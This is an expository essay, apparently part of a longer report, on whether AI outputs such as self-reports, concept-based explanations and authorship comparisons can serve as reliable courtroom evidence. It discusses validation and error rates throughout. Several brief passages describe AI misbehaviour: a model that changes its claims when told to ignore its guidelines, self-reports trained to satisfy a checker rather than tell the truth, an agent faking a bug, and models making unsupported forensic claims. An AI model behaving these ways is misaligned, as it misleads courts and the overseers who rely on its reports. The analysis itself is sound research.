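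Šekrst's own study examines what models say about consciousness. The phrase "as an AI language model" never appears in 383 billion words and word parts of older training text, but it appears about 2,664 times per billion in the example dialogues that developers later used to train a small model called OLMo 2. The finished model denied being conscious in 23 of 25 replies to a plain question, but claimed to be conscious in 19 of 25 when told to ignore its guidelines. Šekrst concludes that neither answer is evidence about consciousness, because training explains the wording and nothing shows that the wording depends on whether the model is conscious. The models had at most 1.4 billion parameters, and she does not claim that her measurements settle the question for larger ones.

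She then turns the conditions into three requirements, all of them necessary:

- The report stays the same when the questioner rephrases the question, even if the new wording assumes the opposite answer.
- The word "I" refers to the system throughout.
- Either no stage of training made that form of words the model's default, or changing an independently identified internal state, with the prompt fixed, changes the report.

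For the letters, an examiner could ask neutrally whether the detective's remark mattered, then ask twice more, once in words that assume it did and once in words that assume it did not. If the reply changes to match the wording, it fails the first requirement. The second requirement is a problem if the lawyer asks in a new chat and pastes in the old answer. The model then has only the text to go on, so any "I" in its reply refers to an earlier run whose internal values it does not have.

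The first requirement seems too strict as an absolute rule. Leading questions sway human witnesses too, and courts still hear their testimony. A model's report could depend partly on its internal state and partly on how the question is worded, and an examiner could measure the effect of the wording and count it as error. OLMo 2's reversal would discredit its reports under either approach.

The causal requirement is better founded, but it is only a minimum. Šekrst accepts Lindsey's experiment as a genuine but unreliable example of a report that depends on an internal state. A judge applying Rule 702 would also want to know how often such reports are right, and few judges would consider a 20% success rate reliable.

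It is hard to identify the state independently of the report. Šekrst cites the swaps by Gurnee and colleagues as an example of how to do it, but Gurnee and colleagues found their patterns by looking for whatever tends to make the model say a word, which comes close to defining the state by the report. Their experiments on reasoning are more convincing. The model gave 8 as the number of legs on the animal that spins webs, and when the researchers swapped the pattern for "spider" with the one for "ant", it gave 6. The pattern evidently carried information about the animal as well as making the model more likely to say its name.

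### Reports trained to satisfy a checker

Šekrst observes that the people who rate a model's replies in ordinary training cannot see its internal states, so they cannot reward a true report over a false one. Li and colleagues' method avoids this problem because an experiment determines the correct reply. But training rewards whatever the checker accepts, so a model may learn to pass the check without reporting the real cause.

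Two of CASE's four tests, substituting the reasoning and substituting the question, closely resemble exercises from its training. None of the four tests checks whether the written reasoning mentions a misleading cue, which is what the builder's lawyer most needs to know.

Pres and colleagues acknowledge that their proposal may favor persuasive explanations over accurate ones if people judge whether the explanations are consistent. They also cite research in which consistency training made specially prepared models more inclined to agree with users.

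Training a model to report on its behaviour can also change that behaviour. Gurnee and colleagues trained Claude Haiku 4.5 to reflect on ethical principles if someone interrupted it during a task. They then had it summarise, without interruptions, work in which an agent had faked a software bug. Its average dishonesty score fell from 0.25 to 0.07, and rose back to 0.22 when they removed the internal patterns for words about ethics and reflection. This is good for honesty, but it complicates using such a model in court. Error rates measured before the training might no longer apply, and a newly trained version's explanation might not describe the version the detective used.

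To detect reports that merely satisfy the checker, an examiner can test the model on kinds of influence that its training did not include. If the developer trained the model on hints that state an answer, the examiner could put the suspect's name in a file name, change the order of the emails, or add a remark about a different suspect. The examiner should rerun the model to find out whether each change affects the answer, rather than ask another language model to judge. If the model correctly reports 85% of the influences that resemble its training but only 30% of the new kinds, its denial that the detective's remark mattered should carry little weight, unless that remark closely resembles the training hints.

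## Building systems whose reasoning can be read

Even when a model is well trained to report on its own calculation, nobody can follow that calculation, so an examiner has to check the report by experiment. Other researchers instead build self-explaining systems, in which the steps a person can read are the steps that produce the output. In practice, only part of such a system is readable, and an expert who brings one to court should be able to say which part.

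### From DARPA's programme to self-explaining networks

DARPA, the US military's research agency, ran a programme called Explainable AI from 2017 to 2021. Some of its teams built models with a readable structure, some trained neural networks to learn features that are easier to explain, and others built simple models that imitate opaque ones. In *Explainable AI (XAI)*, Turek, the programme's last manager, summarised its studies, which had about 12,700 participants. People preferred decisions with explanations to decisions alone. But explanations improved their performance only when the task was hard enough, and the effort of interpreting them could make performance worse. In one study of lung scans, radiologists got better at predicting the algorithm's answer than at predicting whether the patient had the condition. A juror could likewise learn to predict a program's conclusion about the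 letters without learning who wrote them.

DARPA had assumed that the most accurate models would be the hardest to explain. By the end of the program, its managers had some evidence that explanation could improve accuracy. One technique checked whether a classifier was relying on the same kind of visual evidence as in training, and raised the classifier's accuracy on bird photographs from 82.3% to 85.0%. The managers also concluded that no single kind of explanation suits every user.

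In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018; journal version 2019) argued against using one model to explain another. An imitation that agrees with the original 90% of the time misrepresents it in the other 10% of cases. Even near-perfect agreement doesn't show that the two models use the same factors. Suppose a program predicts re-arrest from age and criminal record, both of which are correlated with race. Someone could imitate it well with a model that uses race, and wrongly conclude that the program does too.

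Rudin proposed instead to use a readable model from the start. COMPAS, a commercial program that US courts use to predict re-arrest, needs more than 130 facts about a person. She reports that a model with three rules, based on age and number of past crimes, is equally accurate. The form for the short model is also easier to fill in correctly. If each entry has an independent 1% chance of being wrong, about 73% of forms with 130 entries contain a mistake.

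She also proposed a rule, summarised in *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021), that nobody should use a black box for a decision that deeply affects lives unless they can prove that no interpretable model is similarly accurate. A prosecutor would find that almost impossible to prove, because someone might later build a better interpretable model. With letters, someone must also first decide which features of the writing to record.

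A network can learn those facts. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *Towards Robust Interpretability with Self-Explaining Neural Networks*, designed a network whose output is a sum:

output = θ₁(x) × h₁(x) + θ₂(x) × h₂(x) + … + θₖ(x) × hₖ(x)

Here x is the input, each h is the strength of a concept in that input, and each θ is the concept's weight. If the misspelling "definately" has a strength of 1 and a weight of 0.6, and the phrase "for the record" has a strength of 1 and a weight of 0.3, the score for the builder is 0.9. The weights depend on the input, so "definately" could have a higher weight in a letter with no other mistakes.

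If the network could change the weights freely, it could produce any score from the same concepts, and Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola accept that it would then be no more interpretable than an ordinary network. They therefore penalise it during training when the weights don't match the effect of small changes in the concepts on the score, so that similar inputs get similar explanations. A person can read the final sum, but not the separate networks that calculate the concepts' strengths and the weights. The researchers report accuracy similar to that of ordinary networks on tasks such as recognising handwritten digits, though a stronger penalty can reduce it.

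### A bottleneck for the letters

In a concept bottleneck model, people name the concepts in advance. The first part of the model, the encoder, scores each concept, and the second part calculates the answer from those scores. For the letters, a linguist might choose habits of spelling, phrasing and tone:

| Habit | Score | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writes "definately" | 1 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
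| Opens complaints with "for the record" | 1 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Complains sarcastically | 0.95 | 2.0 | 1.9 |
| Starting value | | | −3.0 |
| Total | | | 1.0 |

The usual conversion turns a total of 1.0 into a 73% probability that the builder wrote the letters. The defence can see every weight and ask where it came from. If the linguist thinks the letters are angry but not sarcastic, she can set the sarcasm score to 0, which lowers the probability to 29%.

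The table does not show how the encoder arrived at 0.95. Anyone can repeat a text search for "definately", but detecting sarcasm takes a learned network with its own criteria for what counts as sarcastic. In this example, sarcasm contributes more than either of the other habits. A system limited to habits that a search can count would be readable from beginning to end, but it would miss anything the linguist could not put on a list.

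### Information that leaks past the named concepts

Suppose the encoder has learned to score sarcasm at 0.60 in most sarcastic letters and at 0.95 in those that also mention a city contract. Both scores correctly indicate sarcasm, but the higher one raises the probability that the builder wrote the letter from 57% to 73%, because the builder's emails are full of complaints about a contract. Any other disappointed bidder might also write about the contract. The table would attribute the increase to sarcasm, even though the mention of the contract caused it.

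Researchers call this leakage. Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, define it with mutual information, which measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. A concept leaks information about the answer if:

information that the model's score gives about the answer > information that the true concept gives about the answer

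A score can also leak information about other concepts. Parisini and colleagues imagine a model that recommends cancer treatment from a tissue sample. The right treatment depends on whether the cancer has spread, but none of the named concepts records that, so the model may encode it in the score for how aggressive the tumour looks. A doctor who corrected that score would change the recommendation for no medical reason.

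Researchers trace leakage to several causes, including an incomplete list of concepts, too little training on the concepts, and scores that can hold too much information. Some newer models represent each concept with a list of numbers. These models can be more accurate, but *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) warns that they may be even less interpretable because they tend to leak more.

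The surest protection is a hard bottleneck, which converts every score to yes or no, so that 0.60 and 0.95 are treated the same, and trains the two parts separately. The encoder can still give the wrong yes or no. If its input also includes the detective's remark, the remark might bias it toward labeling the letters sarcastic. The developer can easily prevent this particular error by giving the encoder only the letters and emails.

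Some bottlenecks do nothing at all. Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models*, studied image classifiers in which both parts only multiply and add. Two such steps in a row are equivalent to one:

answer = W₂ × (W₁ × image features) = W × image features

The concepts in the middle then need not affect the answer. These models were still more than 85% accurate on a set of 100 kinds of image when the researchers replaced the concepts with random strings or terms from Roman law. Tapli and colleagues fix the problem by adding a step to the encoder that does more than multiply and add. An examiner could apply their test to the letters by replacing the linguist's habits with nonsense, retraining the model, and checking whether it still identified authors equally well. If it did, the table of habits would not explain how the model identifies authors.

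### When a leaky model is more accurate

*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues that some leakage is worth having because a list of concepts is almost never complete. Espinosa Zarlenga trained models to identify bird species using only 22 named concepts. A model with little leakage got 47.6% right, while a hybrid model with another 500 unnamed internal values got 73.3%.

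The hybrid made some use of the named concepts. Espinosa Zarlenga had trained it to give the right species when someone supplied the true concepts, and its answers improved as he corrected more of the concepts. For each species, he compared the five most heavily weighted items in the two models. On average, 4.31 of the five matched, close to the 4.45 for two versions of the low-leakage model trained from different starting points. Without the special training, the average was 2.01.

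This is good evidence that a leaky model can use its named concepts sensibly. He concludes that a partial explanation with high accuracy is better than an equally partial one with low accuracy, which is hard to dispute for identifying birds. In a criminal court, however, the defendant also needs to know about the cause the explanation leaves out. In a hybrid model of authorship, the 500 unnamed values could encode the topic of the letters. The expert could switch those values off and report how many answers changed, which would at least show the jury how much of the decision the named habits cannot account for.

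The gap of 26 percentage points depends on how much the 22 concepts miss, so it is not a general measure of the performance lost by making a system readable. The gap would probably shrink with a fuller list.

### Concept bottlenecks in language models

Sun, Oikarinen and colleagues (2024), in *Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models*, added bottlenecks to language models that classify text. ChatGPT proposed the concepts for each class, such as "overpriced" for negative restaurant reviews. Another program scored how closely each training text matched each concept. The researchers then trained a layer of the model to reproduce those scores and a final layer to calculate the class from them. Accuracy was close to that of an ordinary model on all four sets of texts. On film reviews, for example, the bottleneck model scored 94.1% and the ordinary model 94.6%. On Yelp reviews, the scores were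 98.1% and 97.8%.

In one questionable step before training the concept layer, the researchers set a concept's score to zero whenever it belonged to a different class from the text. A positive review that mentions high prices thus gets zero for "overpriced". This raised accuracy by 3.5 percentage points on average, but it trains the concept layer's scores to reflect the class as well as the concept. When the researchers removed "overpriced" from the trained model, its classification of 2,726 reviews changed from negative to positive. Another language model judged that 2,162 of these reviews did complain about the price. The original classifications of the other 564, or 21%, had apparently depended on an "overpriced" score that reflected something other than a complaint about price.

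The same step would be worse in an authorship model. If the linguist listed "definately" as one of the builder's habits, training would set that habit's score to zero in every letter by someone else, even those that contained the misspelling. The model would learn that only the builder makes this mistake.

Sun and colleagues tested faithfulness by asking online workers whether texts matched their concepts and which of two explanations was better. The workers rated the match at 4.12 out of 5 on average for the team's model and 2.75 for an earlier method. But these ratings measure how plausible the explanations are, not how faithful. The "overpriced" experiment is better evidence of faithfulness because it changed the model.

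Writing text is harder than classifying it, since no list of concepts covers everything a sentence might need. Sun and colleagues therefore put an unreadable layer beside the concept layer and trained it to discard information about the named concepts, which were very broad, such as sport or business for news stories. They measured fluency by perplexity, which is how poorly another language model predicts the text, so lower is better. With this design, perplexity rose from 6.62 to 13.03 for Yelp reviews but fell from 41.50 to 37.59 for encyclopedia entries. The researchers consider such differences too small to matter. Even so, most of what makes one sentence different from another passes through the unreadable layer.

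### Transformers with very few connections

A concept bottleneck makes the last stage of a model readable. OpenAI researchers Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) tried to simplify the whole network in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*. They trained small transformers, the type of network behind chatbots, on Python code. After each training step, they set all but the largest connection strengths to zero, leaving only about one in 1,000 in the sparsest models. With so few connections, a network is less able to spread a concept over many neurons.

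The circuits for 20 simple tasks were on average about 16 times smaller than in ordinary models of similar ability. One task was to close a quotation with the same kind of mark, single or double, that opened it. The complete circuit for this task had 12 parts and nine connections. One neuron detected the opening quotation mark and another recorded which kind it was. An attention mechanism then located the detected mark and copied its kind to the end of the text. The model could still do a task when the researchers froze everything outside that task's circuit at its average value, but it did much worse when they froze the circuit instead.

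Another circuit shows how reading a mechanism can help a court. The model decided whether to close one bracket or two by averaging a signal from the opening brackets over all the preceding text. Gao and colleagues realised that a long list would dilute the average, and the model did fail on long lists, as did ordinary models of similar ability. If an expert found that an authorship program averaged misspellings over a whole text in this way, the defence would know to ask for tests on letters of different lengths.

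Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as ordinary models of comparable ability. The researchers think they are unlikely ever to match the most capable models. Reading them is also slow, as each of the three circuits studied closely took about a day of a researcher's work. In harder tasks, some concepts were still spread over several parts.

*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial fraction of the remaining connections can be explained one at a time, unlike those in ordinary models. That is encouraging, but comparing two people's prose would presumably involve far more connections than matching a quotation mark.

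Gao and colleagues also trained a sparse model alongside an ordinary one, with "bridges" that translate internal values between them. When they changed the sparse model's record of the quotation mark from double to single and translated the change across a bridge, the ordinary model became much more likely to write a single mark. An examiner might one day use a bridge to study a commercial chatbot. But the sparse model, like the replacement models behind attribution graphs, might work differently from the ordinary one.

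### A language model built around concepts

Guide Labs, a company that develops interpretable models, has applied the bottleneck idea to a general language model with 8 billion parameters. Guide Labs' *Steerling-8B* (2026) describes how the model splits its internal state into three parts just before it predicts the next piece of text. About 33,000 concepts have names that people can understand, and the company trained the model to recognise them. Another 100,000 or so are patterns that the model found for itself. A residual holds everything else. The last step only adds, so the score for each possible next piece divides exactly:

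score = contributions of named concepts + contributions of discovered concepts + contribution of the residual

If the detective had used this model, an expert could list the concepts that contributed to the model naming the builder. A large contribution from a concept like "criminal investigation" would help the defence. The expert could suppress that concept and run the comparison again. The expert could also measure the effect of a word in the prompt by replacing it with a blank that the model was trained to handle. An ordinary model may react unpredictably to a blank, so this model provides a better baseline for measuring the effect of the detective's remark.

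The exact sum covers only the last step. Before that, a transformer calculates how active each concept is, and that calculation is as opaque as in any other model. Guide Labs found that concepts supplied over 84% of the contributions on text it had held back from training, and that removing the residual had only a small effect on several tests. But the 84% includes the discovered concepts, which nobody named in advance, so the share a juror could read is smaller.

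A commenter discussing *Steerling-8B* in an online forum objected that training a model to match labelled concepts could make it look interpretable even if those concepts had no causal effect on its decisions. This is only partly right, because the final score is a sum, so whatever carries a label does affect the output. But it is uncertain whether the label describes it accurately, as with "overpriced". Guide Labs reports that the model scores 96.2% at detecting its named concepts, where guessing would score 50%. That doesn't rule out leakage, since a concept's score can identify the concept correctly and also carry other information.

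Guide Labs' *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) gives Steerling-8B's average on seven benchmarks as 51.6, while six ordinary models of similar size scored between 48.2 and 67.3. All six were trained with more computation, about 2 to 16 times as much, so these scores don't isolate the effect of readability on performance. For a fairer comparison, the company trained models with and without the concept module using equal computation. The models with the module predicted text slightly less well, and the gap did not grow as the models got larger. If this holds at much greater scale, reduced accuracy may not be what stops developers from building such models. Guide Labs calls Steerling-8B "not a fully transparent model".

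### Programs and proofs that a separate checker runs

A language model can also translate a question into a program or a set of logical statements and leave conventional software to work out the answer. In 2023, Qing Lyu and colleagues built a system that works this way. It was more accurate than ordinary written reasoning on nine of ten sets of questions, so making reasoning readable need not reduce accuracy on suitable problems. Everything from the program to the answer can be inspected, but the model that translates the question is still opaque.

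For the letters, the model might write a program that searches texts by 10,000 other people. Suppose 2% of them write "definately" and 5% open complaints with "for the record". The program multiplies the two rates to estimate that one person in 1,000 has both habits. Both sides can run the program, get the same figure, and read the line that multiplies the rates. The defence can then object that this line assumes the habits are unrelated. If 60 of the 10,000 people have both, the combination is six times as common as estimated. If a chatbot merely called the combination "highly distinctive", the defence would have no calculation to challenge.

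The program would not show why the model chose those two habits. The model might have considered 50 and kept the two that matched because the detective had told it whom he suspected. The police could rule this out by having the model write the program, including the list of habits, before it saw the letters, the emails or the builder's name, and then running the program unchanged. The opaque model could still choose poor habits.

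A model can go further than writing a program and write a formal proof, with each step in a strict logical language. A small program called a proof checker, such as Lean, accepts the proof only if every step follows from earlier steps or the stated assumptions. Nobody then needs to know how the model found the proof. But a proof that the builder wrote the letters would need assumptions about how people write, which the checker cannot verify.

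Proof would be more useful for the counting program. It could show that the program meets its written specification for every possible text, which could address the judges' concern in *Pickett* about unchecked software. People still have to write or approve that specification. If it covers only the lower-case spelling, the checker will accept a program that misses "Definately" at the start of a sentence.

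## Validating a system whose reasoning cannot be explained

Validation means running a system on cases with known answers that resemble the case at hand, and counting its mistakes. A prosecutor can use it to measure how often a chatbot correctly names the author of a letter, even though a proof checker cannot help because the chatbot has no written specification. A party who cannot explain how a system works can still validate it, and can rely on the results if the court accepts tests in place of an explanation.

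### The standard of foundational validity

In the 2016 report that faulted hair comparison, the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST) also set out what tests must show before anyone should believe a forensic comparison. A method has foundational validity if studies show that it is repeatable, reproducible and accurate, at measured levels that suit its intended use. Validity as applied means that the examiner used the method properly in the case and claimed no more than the studies support. PCAST intended the two ideas to correspond to requirements (c) and (d) of Rule 702.

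Scientists can validate some methods one step at a time, because every step has a precise definition. Where a method depends on an examiner's judgement, PCAST says they must treat it as a "black box" in the examiner's head. They test it by giving many examiners many problems with known answers and counting the errors. A language model is a machine, but nobody has defined the steps it uses to compare authors, so it needs the same kind of study.

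PCAST accepts nothing in place of these studies, whether long experience, professional certificates or agreement among practitioners. Hair comparison had all three, but when the FBI re-examined its hair cases with DNA tests in 2002, 11% of the hairs that had matched under the microscope came from different people. Until someone measures the chatbot's error rate, a jury can infer very little about who wrote the letters from its statement that they share a misspelling with the emails.

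### Designing a test for the letters

An examiner who wanted to validate the comparison could proceed as follows:

1. Write down the task, the prompt, the model version, the settings and the rule for reading the answers before seeing any results.
2. Collect pairs of texts by known authors, some pairs by one person and some by two, that resemble the letters and emails.
3. Keep the right answers from the model and from the people running the test.
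4. Run every pair and record every answer, including refusals.
5. Report how often the model missed a true match and how often it declared a false one, with the margin of uncertainty for each.
6. Publish the texts, prompts and results, and have a group with no stake in the outcome repeat the study on new texts.

The second step takes the most work. *Validation in Forensic Text Comparison* requires a test to reflect the conditions of the case and use relevant data. It concentrates on differences in topic, for instance by comparing texts about beauty products with texts about films and television. The threatening letters and the builder's business emails also differ in topic, so a test on pairs of business emails would be too easy. Language also matters, as in *GerAV* (2026), where a model trained to compare authors on English tweets scored 0.12 lower on German ones, on a scale from 0 to 1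 that combines missed and false matches. *Large Language Models and Forensic Linguistics* (2025) warns that the technology that helps forensic linguists can also help people evade them, so if the writer of the letters might have had a chatbot polish them, the test needs some polished letters.

None of this is unique to AI. *Consensus on validation of forensic voice comparison* (Morrison, Enzinger and colleagues, 2021) says that since the 1960s people have called for voice comparison to be tested under casework conditions.

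The third step protects against suggestion. PCAST describes a study by Itiel Dror and Greg Hampikian of a real rape case with a difficult DNA mixture. The two original experts knew that one suspect had implicated another as part of a plea bargain, and they concluded that the implicated man's DNA could be in the mixture. Dror and Hampikian showed the same data to 17 other experts without this background. Only one agreed with the original experts, and 12 excluded the man. Because the detective's prompt included his remark, a test of what he did must include a similar remark in every prompt, whether or not the person it names wrote the text.

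### Two error rates and their limits

Suppose the examiner tests 600 pairs and gets these results:

| | Model says one author | Model says two authors |
|---|---|---|
| 300 pairs by one author | 270 | 30 |
| 300 pairs by two authors | 0 | 300 |

detection rate = 270 ÷ 300 = 90%

false match rate = 0 ÷ 300 = 0%

A single accuracy figure of 95% would hide the difference between these rates, and the false match rate matters more to the builder.

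It would be wrong to tell the jury that the model never makes a false match. If its true rate were 1%, the chance of seeing none in 300 independent trials would be 0.99 multiplied by itself 300 times, or about 5%. By convention, statisticians report the highest rate that would still leave a 5% chance of such a clean result. A shortcut called the rule of three gives nearly the same answer:

upper limit on the error rate ≈ 3 ÷ (number of trials without an error) = 3 ÷ 300 = 1%

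With 100 trials without an error, the limit is 3%, and supporting a claim of one error in 10,000 would take about 30,000 such trials. The trials also have to be independent. If the examiner makes all 300 pairs from the writing of ten people, the model may do well only because those ten are easy to tell apart. For the detection rate, the cautious figure is the lower limit, about 87% here.

Refusals to give a definite answer can distort both rates. PCAST gives the extreme example of a method that produces 990 inconclusive results, 10 false matches and no correct answers in 1,000 tests. Someone could report a false match rate of 1%, even though every definite answer was wrong. PCAST therefore recommends giving the jury the false match rate among definite answers. Chatbots often hedge, so the examiner has to decide beforehand whether "probably the same writer" counts as a match. Choices like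 this help explain why the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules thinks parties may struggle to establish an error rate without an expert.

A test also needs cases in which there is nothing to find. In *Evidence-Grounded LLM-Assisted Android Mobile Forensic Reporting* (2026), Das, Ahmed and colleagues had three language models write reports on the contents of phones. In one case the evidence supported 27 reportable facts, and all three models found every one. In the other it supported none, but the models still made a total of 65 claims, of which 38 were unsupported and one was contradicted by the evidence. Testing only the first case would have missed the models' tendency to make claims when there is nothing to report.

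### From an error rate to a probability

Even a false match rate of 1% does not make it 99% likely that the builder wrote the letters. The rate describes how often the model matches texts by different people. The jury wants to know how likely it is that one person wrote the texts, given that the model matched them. The likelihood ratio connects the two:

likelihood ratio = detection rate ÷ false match rate = 0.90 ÷ 0.01 = 90

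A match is thus 90 times as likely if the builder wrote the letters as if someone else did. How far that should move a juror depends on the odds before the comparison. Suppose those were 1 to 1,000, because about a thousand other people had a similar grievance and nothing else pointed to the builder:

odds after the match = (1 ÷ 1,000) × 90 = 0.09

probability = 0.09 ÷ (1 + 0.09) ≈ 8%

The result is less surprising because, if the comparison were run on everyone, the model would have a 90% chance of matching the true author but would also match about 10 of the 1,000 innocent people. If other evidence had narrowed the field to 20 losing bidders, the odds before the comparison would be 1 to 19, and the same match would raise the probability of authorship to about 83%.

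PCAST notes that people may disagree widely about the starting odds and jurors may not follow the calculation. Some commentators would therefore give jurors only the error rates and let them combine these with the other evidence. An expert on language models has no special knowledge of who held a grudge against the city, so they should probably leave the starting odds to the jury. But jurors who hear only "1% false matches" may well take it to mean the match is 99% certain, and a worked example might prevent that.

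The calculation also assumes that the match is independent of the other evidence. If the model named the builder partly because the detective suspected him, a juror who starts from the reasons for that suspicion and then adds the match counts those reasons twice. The test with remarks in the prompt would measure how serious this is. Suppose a remark raises the detection rate to 95% and the false match rate to 38%. The likelihood ratio then falls to 2.5, and the probability with 20 losing bidders falls from 83% to about 12%.

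### Two DNA programs in one prosecution

Programs that interpret DNA mixtures report a likelihood ratio directly. They have had far more testing than any chatbot's opinion on authorship, and their history shows how a validated program can still produce unreliable evidence.

In *People v. Hillary*, a New York murder case, the important DNA sample came from under the victim's fingernails. The police laboratory could neither include nor exclude Oral Nicholas Hillary as a contributor. The laboratory had its data analyzed with the program TrueAllele, but the result was inconclusive. Prosecutors later sent the data to John Buckleton, a developer of the rival program STRmix, and wanted to use his analysis against Hillary.

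STRmix needs settings specific to the laboratory that processed the sample. The police laboratory had not run the tests that determine them, so Buckleton took values from other sources, relying on the program's tolerance for small inaccuracies. He called this the next best practice. In *Decision and Order DNA Analysis Admissibility* (Catena, 2016), the judge accepted that scientists generally regarded STRmix as reliable, but excluded its results because the laboratory had not validated it on its own samples. In PCAST's terms, the program had foundational validity, but the prosecution could not show validity as applied. The judge acquitted Hillary after a trial without a jury.

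The developers still disagreed about what the sample showed. STRmix's *The People of the State of New York versus Oral Nicholas Hillary* reported that the victim's DNA outweighed the other contributor's by about 100 to 1. Using the laboratory's threshold of 50 units, below which an analyst ignores a signal, it counted 11 genetic markers matching Hillary and none unexplained. Cybergenetics, which makes TrueAllele, replied that STRmix would have excluded Hillary at a threshold of 30. Both companies had a commercial interest in the answer. But PCAST, reporting a few weeks after the ruling, suggested that the smaller contributor to a two-person mixture should supply at least about 10% of the DNA. The smaller contributor to this sample supplied only about 1%, so it is unsurprising that the choice of threshold could matter so much.

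In the final version of its review of DNA mixtures, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2024) concludes that no sample has a single true likelihood ratio, because the figure depends on the analyst's assumptions and the program's model. One study in the review made 152 comparisons between likelihood ratios from the programs STRmix and TrueAllele. The two were within a factor of 100 in 52% of comparisons and differed by a factor of 10,000 or more in 26%. Most of these differences would not have changed the conclusion, but those in 9% of the comparisons could have. For one four-person mixture, TrueAllele's likelihood ratio was strong evidence against a person's DNA being present, while STRmix's was strong evidence for it.

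Other comparisons are more reassuring. *DNA Mixture Deconvolution* reports that STRmix gave consistent results across 31 laboratories and 2,825 mixtures, and that its figures for mixtures generally come within a factor of ten of those from EuroForMix, an open-source program. The programs tend to diverge on samples with very little DNA from one contributor, which are the samples most likely to cause a dispute in court. Agreement doesn't prove accuracy, since two programs can share a mistaken assumption.

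NIST thinks it inappropriate to apply a general statement about reliability to a particular case. An assessor needs results from known samples similar in complexity to the sample in the case. Some laboratories invited NIST to inspect their validation data privately, but it declined because the public would then have to trust NIST instead of the laboratories.

The review also quotes a warning that directly checking a likelihood ratio of one billion would take more than a billion tests on people who did not contribute to the sample, unless researchers used statistical shortcuts. The same limit applies to the letters. If the chatbot wrote that the odds were a million to one in favour of the builder, 300 clean trials would support a ratio of only about 90.

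### Good photographs and poor ones

In face recognition, the error rate depends heavily on the images used. In NIST's 2018 evaluation, which used a database of 26.6 million photographs, the best programs failed to find the right person in about 0.2% of searches, compared with 4% in 2014. The best programs have improved since. But such figures come mostly from fairly clear photographs, and a police officer may have only a dark frame from a shop's camera. Singh and Devi (2026), in *Reliability and Admissibility of AI-Generated Forensic Evidence in Criminal Trials*, cite an experiment with synthetic faces in which leading programs made more mistakes on degraded images of darker-skinned people than on those of lighter-skinned people. An error rate averaged over everyone would not show that difference, which matters most to darker-skinned defendants.

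The 0.2% figure also covers only searches for people who were in the database. When the culprit is not in it, a program may still return the most similar face. Larger databases produce more false matches. If a program wrongly matches one pair of faces in 10,000, a search of 100,000 innocent people will produce about ten false matches.

The choice of database can determine who comes under suspicion. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules describes a lawsuit over a match from a database consisting largely of people of colour who had received traffic tickets. The officers had no training in the software. The judge let a claim against the police department for failing to train them proceed, but had not yet decided whether it was true. A laboratory measure of the software's accuracy would not have accounted for the makeup of the database or the officers' lack of training.

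### What is harder with language models

A DNA program at least takes the same kind of input every time, whereas a chatbot accepts any text, and small changes in the wording can alter its answer. Melanie Sclar and colleagues found in 2023 that changing a prompt's format, such as its spacing and punctuation, could shift the accuracy of one Llama 2 model by as much as 76 percentage points. Newer models may be steadier, but the error rate still depends on the prompt as well as the model. The examiner should test several wordings and report the worst result along with the average. If the detective improvised his prompt, a published study that used a carefully written prompt may be of little use in judging his result.

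The model may also change without notice. Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou compared the March and June 2023 versions of OpenAI's GPT-4. The product kept the same name, but its accuracy at telling prime numbers from other numbers fell from 84% to 51%. A validation study should therefore give the exact version and date. If the company has withdrawn the version the detective used, tests of its successor are weak evidence of how that version performed, even if the successor is better on average.

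The test texts may also have been in the model's training data. Researchers who study authorship often use the emails of Enron, an energy company that collapsed in 2001, because investigators made hundreds of thousands of them public. A large model's training data probably includes many of these emails with their senders' names attached. The model could then identify an author from memorised emails, which it could not do with the builder's private emails. Testing on new texts that have never been online avoids this problem, but collecting them takes longer than downloading a standard set.

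Finally, no single error rate can cover everything a chatbot does. The models that Das and colleagues tested were perfect at finding facts in one case and unreliable in the other, even though both tasks involved phone reports. The examiner can narrow the task by allowing only three answers, "same author", "different authors" and "cannot tell". The measured rate would then apply to the answer but not to any reasons the model adds. The 600 trials would therefore provide no support for the prosecutor telling the jury that the spelling "definately" identified the builder.

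### Trust based on a record

Philosophers have defended the view that a good record can be enough to justify trusting a system whose reasoning cannot be explained. Under process reliabilism, which Alvin Goldman proposed in 1979, a belief is justified if it comes from a process that usually produces true beliefs, even if the believer cannot describe the process. Juan Durán and Nico Formanek extended the theory to computers in 2018 under the name computational reliabilism, and Durán and colleagues applied it to forensic AI in 2024. Durán and Formanek assess reliability using four kinds of evidence: checks that the program works as intended and matches reality, tests of whether its results hold under small changes, its history of successes and failures, and the judgement of experts who build and use it.

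People often trust technology they don't understand because it has a good record. A passenger can reasonably board a type of aircraft that has made millions of safe flights without knowing how its wings keep it up. By the same reasoning, a judge could trust a comparison program that had passed thousands of tests, even without knowing how it reaches its results.

However, aircraft crashes are hard to miss, and investigators look for their causes. When a program wrongly names the author of a letter, an innocent person may be convicted and the mistake may never be discovered. Years of use in criminal cases are therefore weak evidence of accuracy, as the history of hair comparison shows. Only tests on cases with known answers can show how accurate the program is. Aircraft engineers also understand a great deal about flight, which helps them predict how a plane will behave in weather that no test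 pilot has flown through.

A system can pass its tests for the wrong reason. In 2019 Sebastian Lapuschkin and colleagues described an image classifier that seemed good at recognising horses. About a fifth of the horse photographs carried a line of text naming their source, and the classifier had learned to rely on it. It stopped recognising a horse when the researchers removed the text, and it identified a sports car as a horse when they added it. The test photographs came from the same collection as the training photographs, so relying on the text also worked in testing.

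An explanation can prompt somebody to test for such a flaw. Marco Ribeiro and colleagues showed 27 graduate students the results of the classifier that recognised wolves by the snow. Ten students trusted it, and 12 mentioned snow as something it might be using. After the students saw which parts of the images had influenced it, only three trusted it and 25 mentioned snow. The study was small, but it suggests that even a partial explanation can help people choose better tests.

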